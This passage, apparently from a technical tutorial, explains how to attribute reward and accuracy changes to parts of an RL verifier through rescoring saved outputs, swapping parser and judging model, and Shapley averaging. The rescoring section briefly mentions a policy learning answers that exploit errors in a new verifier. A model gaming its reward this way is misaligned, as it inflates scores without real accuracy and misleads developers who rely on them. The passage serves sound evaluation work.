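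The shared outputs are limited to those the old parser could handle. A verifier could judge them perfectly and still be poor at comparing sets. A developer therefore has to report accuracy on the newly readable outputs separately, without comparing it to the old average.

### Rescoring outputs and swapping components

If the update happened during a training run, the policy changed as well. Suppose the average reward was 0.50 at step 100 with the old verifier and is 0.70 at step 500 with the new one. A developer who has saved the outputs from both steps can score each set with both versions:

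| | Outputs from step 100 | Outputs from step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old verifier | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| New verifier | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new verifier gives 0.10 more reward than the old one on the policy's earlier outputs and 0.12 more on its later outputs. Between the two sets, the reward rises by 0.08 under the old verifier and 0.10 under the new one, so about half of the total rise comes from the change of verifier. The new verifier may give higher rewards without being more accurate, and checking this requires correct labels for at least a sample of both sets. The saved outputs also need regular additions, because a policy may later write answers that exploit errors in the new verifier that the existing outputs don't.

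Rescoring separates the verifier from the policy, but not the parser from the model that judges the parsed answers. To separate those two, the developer can run the old parser with the new judging model and the new parser with the old judging model. The second combination shows how the old model would have judged the 1,800 outputs it never received. If the old model also judges 1,154 of them correctly, and the two models do equally well on the shared outputs, the fall in $c$ comes entirely from the harder mix of outputs.

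Replacing one component at a time only works if the components are separable. A language model that reads and judges an answer in one pass has no parser to replace. The closest alternative is to give it the answer already extracted, by hand or by a trusted program, and count how many errors disappear. Even separable components may need adjusting, because an existing judging model can fail on a new parser's output when the notation is different, which would look like poor judgement.

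### Interactions and Shapley averaging

An interaction exists when the effect of changing one component depends on the state of another. In the example, the interaction is $0.18 \times (-0.02) = -0.0036$, small enough to ignore. But it can also account for the whole effect. If the old parser can't read sets and the old judging model can't compare them, replacing either one alone achieves nothing, while replacing both might raise accuracy by 0.10. A developer who replaces them one at a time would see the whole gain after the second replacement, so that component would appear to have caused all of it. Rewards that multiply component scores have the same property, since a zero for one component makes the whole reward zero.

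Real experiments can have large interactions too. In Dash and colleagues' instruction-following runs, the larger verifier added 5.9 points with the untrained policy's checklists (75.1 to 81.0) but only 0.7 with the exact constraints (85.9 to 86.6).

The same problem affects the stepwise repair of Ji and colleagues' medical claim checker. They raised the evidence limit first and replaced the labelling model last. If they had reversed the order, the evidence limit might have received much less or much more of the credit.

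No experiment can find the one true division in such cases, because the data contain only the results of the combinations. A common convention comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation. It averages each component's contribution over every order in which the components could have changed. If $v(S)$ is the score when the components in $S$ are new and the rest are old, component $i$ receives

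$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i)\bigr],$$

where $n$ is the number of components and $S_i$ contains those that come before $i$ in a given order.

With two components there are only two orders, so the averaging in the reading and judgement example is already a Shapley average. In Dash and colleagues' case, the total gain is 11.5 points, from 75.1 to 86.6. Changing the checklist adds 10.8 points if it comes first and 5.6 if it comes second, an average of 8.2. Changing the verifier adds 5.9 points if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, an average of 3.3. In the example with sets, each component is credited with 0.05.

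The shares always add up to the total, and a component that makes no difference in any combination gets a share of zero. But the number of combinations doubles with each added component, from 4 for two components to 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Testing them all may be practical when rescoring saved outputs, but rarely when every combination requires a training run, as it did for Dash and colleagues.

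A Shapley share also doesn't predict how much a particular upgrade will help. The larger verifier's share is 3.3 points, but a developer who already has exact constraints can expect to gain about 0.7 points from that verifier, and one with the untrained policy's checklists can expect about 5.9. When there are only two components, publishing all four scores is more useful than publishing the shares alone.
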